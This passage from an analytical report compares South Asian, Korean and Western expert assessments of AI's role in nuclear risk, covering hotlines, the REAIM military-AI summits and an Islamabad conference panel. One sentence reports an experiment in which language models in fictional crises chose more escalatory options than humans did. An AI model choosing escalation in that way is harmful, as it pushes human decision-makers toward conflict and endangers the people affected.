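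A separate Stimson Center analysis explains why India has little incentive to negotiate a new agreement on cruise missiles. India can describe the misfire as a single mistake, and accepting new rules because of it would look like a concession to Pakistan.

The 2007 agreement is the closest model for reporting an AI accident. It lasts for five years at a time, and Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced an extension to 2022 in *India responds positively to Pakistan's proposal for extension in the bilateral Agreement* (2017). Neither government appears to have announced another, so the agreement may have lapsed. No known accident has tested it. Even if it is still in force, it would not cover a malfunctioning conventional drone unless a nuclear weapon was involved.

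This record gives only limited support to Meegoda's preference for binding measures. India and Pakistan have carried out the annual exchange for decades, partly because it requires so little of them, but the lists are still incomplete even though the exchange is binding.

Two of the ideas in the South Asian volume also appear in the Lahore memorandum of February 1999, in which India and Pakistan agreed to consult on nuclear doctrine and to conclude an agreement on incidents at sea. The two countries have never concluded the sea agreement, and by 2024 they had held no official nuclear talks for a decade.

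### Unofficial talks

Track 2 dialogues, which bring together experts and former officials, can continue when governments are not talking. China, India and Pakistan have taken part in several, but Topychkanov found in 2020 that the three countries still avoided the subjects of nuclear weapons and emerging technology. Malik, by contrast, wrote in 2026 that track 2 talks and academic research have identified the risks well, but that governments have failed to act on them.

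Outsiders have organised much of the discussion of AI. SIPRI brought Indians and Pakistanis together in Beijing in 2018, and British-funded researchers did so in Bahrain in 2026, although the Bahrain simulations did not test AI. These were individual projects, and there is no public sign of a regular track 2 dialogue devoted to AI and nuclear weapons in South Asia or between the two Koreas.

Participants in a single workshop can identify a danger, but a standing group could re-examine it after each crisis. After the May 2025 crisis, for example, retired Indian and Pakistani air defence officers could have told each other which radar tracks had confused them. Their governments might forbid this, since the information would also help an enemy.

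### The summits on military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the Singapore research school RSIS, compares support for the summits' three closing documents.

| Summit | States endorsing | United States | China | Human control of nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
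| The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes | Not a main commitment |
| Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No | Included |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 40 by late February | No | No | Left out |

The Seoul document came closest to what regional experts had asked for. The Manila Times (2024) reports that the document called for humans, not AI, to make the key decisions on using nuclear weapons. It was not legally binding, and India did not endorse it.

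The 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, had less support. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reports that only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the declaration at first. REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later listed 45 countries, including Pakistan, South Korea and Japan but not India or North Korea.

An expert commission set up through REAIM had recommended a permanent forum for dialogue and a legally binding agreement on human control of nuclear use, but the summit adopted neither. RSIS says the nuclear commitment is missing because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on their arsenals. This is only part of the explanation, because the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan had accepted the principle of human control in Seoul.

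The REAIM document includes several of Nishida's smaller ideas. It invites states to share their policies, hold joint exercises, explore visits to military AI facilities and consider crisis communication, all voluntarily and subject to national security. India and Pakistan could arrange such visits without accepting any limit on their weapons, but India has not endorsed the document.

The summits' decline also weakens Choi's plan to use them to influence North Korea. RSIS found no indication of whether there would be a fourth summit. South Korea and the Netherlands have also sponsored UN resolutions on military AI, which reach more countries than the summits, but North Korea voted against the one adopted in 2025.

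### Which proposals governments have tried

| Proposal | What has happened |
|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launches | Separate or multinational declarations, but no joint India–Pakistan statement |
| Ban on autonomous weapons | UN talks since 2014, with no treaty by February 2026 |
| Sharing policies and visiting facilities | Voluntary commitments in 2026 |
| Incidents-at-sea agreement | Promised by India and Pakistan in 1999 but not concluded |
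| Risk-reduction centres in South Asia | Not set up |
| Official regional talks on doctrine and AI | No public sign |
| Treaty resolution on nuclear-powered weapons | No public sign |
| Drone hotline or ban on hacking nuclear command | No public sign |

Governments have been most willing to declare that humans will control nuclear launches, since few wanted to give that power to a machine. They have avoided commitments that would expose their software or restrict conventional weapons. Some internal safeguards, such as Khan's pause-and-verify rule or Sethi's air gap, may already exist in secret. If so, they protect against accidents but don't reassure rivals who are unaware of them.

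A drone-incident channel would be one of the easier proposals to try next, since it would not require inspections or a definition of autonomy. India and Pakistan already have a military hotline, which their armies' operations chiefs used to agree the ceasefire of 10 May 2025. They could add a standard drone message giving the time, the place and whether the flight was intentional. India would have to accept a new measure with Pakistan, however, and both armies would have to admit mistakes quickly enough for the message to be useful.

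## How regional and Western assessments differ

Regional and Western experts describe much the same ways AI could contribute to a nuclear war. They differ more over whose AI is dangerous, which countries to study and what governments should do. Geography and arsenal size explain part of these differences, and so does who was funded or invited to write.

In BASIC's 2024 survey, which used a seven-point scale, the average of the 11 specialists from outside the region was within half a point of the Indian and Pakistani averages on every rating of AI. The groups were too small to rule out a modest difference, but a large one would probably have shown up.

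The written assessments are harder to compare because AI changed so much in the time between them. SIPRI's Euro-Atlantic volume can fairly be compared with its East Asian and South Asian collections, since all three came from workshops SIPRI held between May 2018 and February 2019. The 2026 papers by Sethi, Sahar Khan and Choi should be compared with Western work from 2025.

### The Western studies

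Vincent Boulanin, a French researcher at SIPRI, edited *Euro-Atlantic Perspectives* (2019), the first volume in the series. Its 14 authors include three Americans and two Russians, so "Western" is a loose label. They worried most that armed forces would overlook the limits of machine learning, which can fail badly in conditions slightly different from those it was trained on. They did not expect AI to transform nuclear strategy soon, because nuclear forces had used automation for decades and adopt new technology slowly, and because no AI system could yet credibly threaten a country's ability to retaliate.

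The American political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that a government's interest in automating its nuclear forces depends mainly on how vulnerable it thinks they are. In 2016 a US general said the air force planned to keep a crew aboard its new bomber. Russia, which fears American conventional forces, was meanwhile developing the Poseidon underwater drone. Horowitz thinks the greatest danger may come from AI in conventional forces. A government afraid of losing a war "at machine speed" might authorise officers in advance to use nuclear weapons, or prepare to launch on warning. He adds that the danger comes from speed, so hypersonic missiles could have the same effect.

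*Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, 2020) concluded the SIPRI project two months after the South Asian collection appeared. Its five authors include the editors of both regional collections and Su Fei, who wrote about Korea, so their agreement with those collections is not independent confirmation. They argue that AI's effect depends partly on which country gains from it. If a dominant country uses AI to improve its nuclear forces, a weaker rival's deterrent suffers, but if the weaker country does so, the balance may become more stable. They find it hard to imagine AI alone causing nuclear use.

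In their June 2025 SIPRI paper, Chernavskikh and Palayer focus on AI outside nuclear systems and distinguish three kinds of escalation. Escalation is *deliberate* if a government intends it, *inadvertent* if a government does not expect its action to escalate the conflict, and *accidental* if it results from a mistake or an unauthorised act. If India struck an air base and Pakistan mistook the strike for an attack on its nuclear forces, India would have escalated inadvertently. Chernavskikh and Palayer also cite a 2024 experiment in which language models, placed in fictional crises, often chose more escalatory options than human participants did.

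American researchers are meanwhile asking again whether nuclear retaliation is still certain. MIT Security Studies Program's *The End of MAD?* (2025), whose title refers to mutually assured destruction, is the programme of a conference on new technology and *damage limitation*, which means destroying or intercepting an enemy's nuclear weapons to reduce the harm they do. The project grew out of recent research suggesting that damage limitation is becoming more feasible, and one session covered tracking mobile missiles. Chernavskikh and Palayer think most retaliatory forces of technologically advanced states will remain survivable in the near term, and they cite an article by Charles Glaser, who introduced the project, in support.

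### Five points of comparison

| Point | Western studies | Regional studies | Kind of difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most feared use | Unreliable AI in nuclear systems; faster conventional war | Surveillance and targeting; faster conventional war | Emphasis |
| Whose AI | Russia's, China's and often their own side's | Usually a rival's | Real |
| States counted | Mainly the United States, Russia and China | India, Pakistan and China, or the two Koreas and the United States | Mostly an effect of who commissioned the work |
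| Failure or mistrust | More on technical flaws | More on hostile intentions | Emphasis, and partly who was invited |
| Remedies | No first use, lower alert, limits on AI models | Hotlines, notifications, regional talks | Partly real |

In 2019 Horowitz thought conventional military uses of AI could be the main danger, and in 2026 Sahar Khan said the same of South Asia in APLN's commentary. But Western and regional experts discuss different weapons at risk. Frank Sauer, a German researcher, discusses Sea Hunter, an American autonomous ship that might track nuclear-armed submarines, while Saima Aman Sial writes mostly about missiles carried on trucks. This difference reflects the two sides' arsenals more than their theories, since Pakistan's nuclear missiles are on land and Sauer also expects drone swarms to help find mobile launchers.

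Horowitz and Sial describe the same process, but Horowitz concentrates on the insecure state that might automate its forces or strike early, and Sial on the stronger state whose weapons cause that insecurity. Horowitz's account could therefore make Pakistan or North Korea look like the state to restrain, whereas Sial's makes it India. The same capability can also look like protection to one government and a threat to another. Damage limitation might save American cities, but a Pakistani planner would see India's version as preparation for a first strike.

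Western authors are also freer to write about their own side's failures. The Swiss researcher Jean-Marc Rickli cites a 2017 British study that found Britain's nuclear-armed submarines vulnerable to hacking. In the same volume, the American Page Stoutland warns that developers and governments might find AI's benefits "irresistible". Indian and Pakistani authors seldom write this way about their own command systems, for the reasons Topychkanov gave. In South Korea, Choi comes closest with her warning about the Kill Chain.

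Western assessments vary in which nuclear-armed states they cover. The Euro-Atlantic volume has separate chapters on American and Russian nuclear forces, and mentions India mainly as a country to include in talks. The 2020 report covers eight nuclear-armed states, including India, Pakistan and North Korea. But Chernavskikh and Palayer rely on American studies that include *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), whose subtitle names only the United States, China and Russia. The European Leadership Network, a think tank in London, studied "European and P5 perspectives" with US State Department funding. The P5 are the five nuclear-armed states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, so this frame excludes India, Pakistan and North Korea. SIPRI says that Indian and Pakistani progress in AI and other new technologies "remains underexplored".

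South Korea has no nuclear weapons, yet it has plans to attack North Korea's missiles. Su and colleagues point out that AI could give countries without nuclear weapons new ways to disrupt a nuclear-armed opponent. Ukraine has already used AI-enabled drones against Russian bomber bases and warning radars, according to Chernavskikh and Palayer. But when asked at a 2025 conference in Islamabad whether a non-nuclear state could destroy a nuclear arsenal, one speaker called success "nearly impossible" because conventional warheads do too little damage. Both views can be right, since South Korea might be able to destroy enough missiles to frighten Kim Jong Un without being able to disarm him.

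**Technical failure or political mistrust.** The Euro-Atlantic volume opens with three chapters on how AI works, and its contributors include a Swedish specialist in autonomous systems and a researcher in mathematical optimisation. With such contributors, it was likely to discuss software errors at length. By contrast, the Pakistani experts in CISS's 2026 survey chose ambiguity about escalation far more often than the risks of autonomous systems.

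Regional and Western assessments are closer than they first appear. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that tension, poor communication and unclear signals would matter at least as much as AI in starting a nuclear war. In SIPRI's press release for the report, *Recent advances in artificial intelligence contribute to nuclear risk*, Saalman calls AI an enabler that is unlikely to be the trigger. Regional authors also worry about technical failure. Topychkanov counts false alarms from immature systems among South Asia's most immediate risks, and Roy fears unpredictable interactions between machines.

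Sauer recommends no-first-use pledges and lower alert levels, which would give leaders time to check a warning. The advice fits the United States and Russia, which keep missiles ready to launch within minutes. It offers much less to Pakistan, which already stores its warheads separately from its missiles and refuses to promise no first use. Anja Kaspersen and Chris King, two UN officials who wrote for the same volume, thought governments should discuss AI at Non-Proliferation Treaty meetings, but India and Pakistan never joined that treaty. The proposals would need different members or different terms to work in South Asia.

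The European Leadership Network wants a moratorium on the AI models that pose the highest nuclear risks until governments agree on how to assess them. Sahar Khan, by contrast, thinks India and Pakistan can reduce the danger without broad arms control. But Western proposals have become more modest. Chernavskikh and Palayer suggest measures that a regional author could easily have proposed: training operators to challenge software, checking information against several sources, and using hotlines and notifications.

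### Four speakers in Islamabad

The Islamabad conference allows a more direct test, because Topychkanov, Rickli, Zafar Khan and the Italian researcher Alice Saltini spoke on the same panel about AI. CISS's *International Conference on Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of Emerging Technologies* correctly dates the conference to 22–23 April 2025, while the introduction to the printed proceedings gives the year as 2024. The panel met on the first day, the day of the Pahalgam attack, so none of the speakers could have known how India would use AI in the fighting that followed.

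All four wanted humans to keep control of nuclear decisions. Rickli and Zafar Khan agreed that a government could act dangerously because it believed in an AI advantage that did not exist. Saltini thought human supervision was necessary but not enough, because people could still act on bad information. She wanted governments to identify the most dangerous uses of AI and limit them, according to the CISS proceedings.

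They disagreed most about the technology. Topychkanov, by then at a Moscow institute, said only narrow AI, built for particular tasks, was relevant to armed forces. He thought AI that could learn and think like a human was decades away. He drew on Soviet writing from the 1960s to the 1980s, which foresaw automated reconnaissance and battlefield command but held that computers could only follow programmed instructions. Saltini argued that advanced general-purpose models were already entering the nuclear field. Rickli expected AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks by themselves, to change military operations and nuclear strategy.

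Saltini and Rickli were closer to the truth about the pace of progress, and "decades" now looks far too long. But neither proved that such models were close to nuclear decisions. Saltini's main evidence was that OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to work with US national laboratories, including some in the nuclear weapons field. Using a model for weapons research is very different from using it to judge a missile warning. Rickli's numbers were also imprecise. He said AI algorithms improved every three to four months, and the proceedings give the gain over six years as "350 to 500,000-fold". If he meant that performance doubled that often, the gain would be between about 260,000-fold and 17 million-fold.

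Zafar Khan, the Pakistani speaker, was one of the sceptics. He argued that commanders, disciplined troops, armour and artillery had decided recent wars in Iraq, Ukraine and Nagorno-Karabakh, even where AI helped. He added that none of these wars was between two nuclear-armed states, so a quick victory in one of them would be weak evidence about a war between India and Pakistan. The panel did not divide along regional lines on technology. A Pakistani and a Russian doubted that AI would change war so dramatically, while an Italian and a Swiss were more alarmed.

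The regional difference appeared in the cases each writer chose. Only Zafar Khan analysed India and Pakistan in detail. Topychkanov mentioned them briefly, as one of several pairs of countries that should resume talks. Saltini generalised across all nuclear-armed states, and Rickli took examples from the United States, Ukraine and Gaza, including Lavender, an Israeli program that identifies people as targets and leaves an operator a few seconds to approve each strike.

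An audience member brought the discussion back to Pakistan by asking how to correct its disadvantage in AI relative to India. Two panellists, whom the proceedings do not name, answered. One recommended arms control in a broad sense, including transparency and consultation, and cited US–Russian and P5 talks as examples. The other said that rules might take many years and could depend on whether leading powers had already acquired the technology. Neither explained how to reduce India's lead, and the second answer implied that Pakistan might have to live with it for a long time.

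Another questioner asked how rivals could agree to keep AI out of nuclear command when each would gain by cheating. A panellist warned that AI could manipulate people's emotions and beliefs, and suggested "subversion control agreements" modelled on Cold War arms control. Such agreements might help against deepfakes, but not against the surveillance that Sial fears. In reply to a third question, a panellist said existing talks focused too much on the P5, and wanted each state to examine where AI might fail in its own command system and promise that AI would not cause inadvertent escalation. That promise would cover more than a pledge to keep a human in the loop, but a rival would find it even harder to check.

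The test has a serious gap because CISS's programme included no Indian speaker. An Indian analyst might have accepted Zafar Khan's doubts about AI but rejected his account of Indian intentions.

### Borrowed theories and local evidence

Regional authors take much of their theory from Western scholars. Sial draws on them for her account of India's move towards counterforce and of AI's effect on submarines. Zafar Khan names eight scholars who write about AI, war or nuclear survivability, all of them at Western universities. They include Kenneth Payne, who thinks AI transforms war, and Anthony King, who doubts it. Khan's source for the argument that AI could expose hidden nuclear weapons is "Preston and Lieber", apparently a misprint for the Americans Daryl Press and Keir Lieber. Pakistani scholars debating whether AI favours a first strike are therefore partly applying a Western debate to India.

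Regional and Western assessments also use many of the same historical examples. Meegoda, Roy, Horowitz, Sauer, and Chernavskikh and Palayer all cite the 1983 false alarm involving Stanislav Petrov. Sethi and Rickli contrast AI's speed with the days President Kennedy had to decide during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, and Roy and Rickli compare machine escalation with stock market crashes. India's accidental launch of a missile into Pakistan in 2022 would be a better example for South Asia in some respects, because a real missile crossed the border and India did not use the foreign secretaries' hotline to explain it.

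Because of this borrowing, a Pakistani essay and its American source do not count as two separate findings. If Sial and a Western scholar both say that India is preparing for counterforce, they may be relying on the same few statements by Indian officials. But a borrowed theory can still be correct, and regional authors add facts that outsiders often lack. Sial describes how different organisations control Pakistan's warheads and missiles. Choi relies more on South Korean sources, including newspapers and a report by Yang Gyu Kim, and her account of the Kill Chain draws little on Western research.

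Western assessments take fewer ideas from regional work than regional assessments take from Western work. Chernavskikh and Palayer cite only one work from an Indian or Pakistani institute, a book edited by Sethi, and they cite it on radioactive fallout, not AI. The two literatures are also hard to separate by author or publisher. SIPRI's "South Asian Perspectives" includes *The extensive role of artificial intelligence in military transformation* (2020), a chapter by Maaike Verbruggen of Brussels. Nazir and Imtiaz, who both have ties to universities in Islamabad, published their study of AI and nuclear risk with an American government centre.

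Some regional authors argue that Western frameworks misrepresent Asia. Cai thinks the Cold War idea of stability is too narrow, and Indian analysts object to treating India and Pakistan as a pair without China. Western researchers have accepted part of this. Boulanin wrote in 2019 that the Soviet–American rivalry seemed to have influenced the Euro-Atlantic authors, and he expected Asian experts to "draw a different picture". SIPRI now says it wants to move the discussion beyond India and Pakistan to include China, Russia and the United States. Acton, however, prefers a narrow definition of stability that researchers can test.

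Another reply, from Chernavskikh and Palayer, keeps the general theory and adds regional conditions to it. Short flight times put more pressure on Indian and Pakistani leaders, but fear of fallout on their own territory may restrain them. Storing warheads separately slows a mistaken launch. This approach handles objections to particular assumptions well. Rickli's 2019 chapter, for example, assumes leaders have about 30 minutes to respond to a nuclear attack, at least three times as long as they would have in South Asia. The approach handles the Indian complaint about China less well, because a third country changes the problem itself. A step that reassures Pakistan may leave India more exposed to China.

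The Asian collections differed less from Western assessments than Boulanin expected. Sial and Sethi both accept the central Western argument that a country may use nuclear weapons early if it fears losing them. The regional critique is strongest on who is involved, how much time they have and which agreements they could accept, and weaker on how AI might push a frightened government towards war.

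### Disagreements within countries

Experts from the same country often disagree more than experts from different countries do. In India, Sethi wants limits on AI in nuclear systems, Kulshrestha is enthusiastic about autonomous weapons, and Patil and Rawat warn against keeping doctrine rigid while other countries adopt AI. In Pakistan, Sial fears that Indian AI could expose Pakistani missiles, while Zafar Khan expects countermeasures to protect them.

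Western experts are just as divided. Press and Lieber think new technology is making nuclear forces much easier to destroy, whereas Glaser's work supports the view that advanced states can still protect most of theirs. Sauer wants governments to slow down. Justin Bronk, a British specialist in air power, warns that potential adversaries will build highly autonomous combat aircraft without waiting for Western Europe to decide. He wants Britain to help shape the rules for these aircraft.

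South Korean experts are perhaps the most clearly split. Choi warns that AI could lead Kim Jong Un to use nuclear weapons prematurely, while Sohn Hanbyeol is confident in deterrence, although both are assessing the same South Korean weapons and the same enemy. Choi's view is much closer to Horowitz's argument than to Sohn's.
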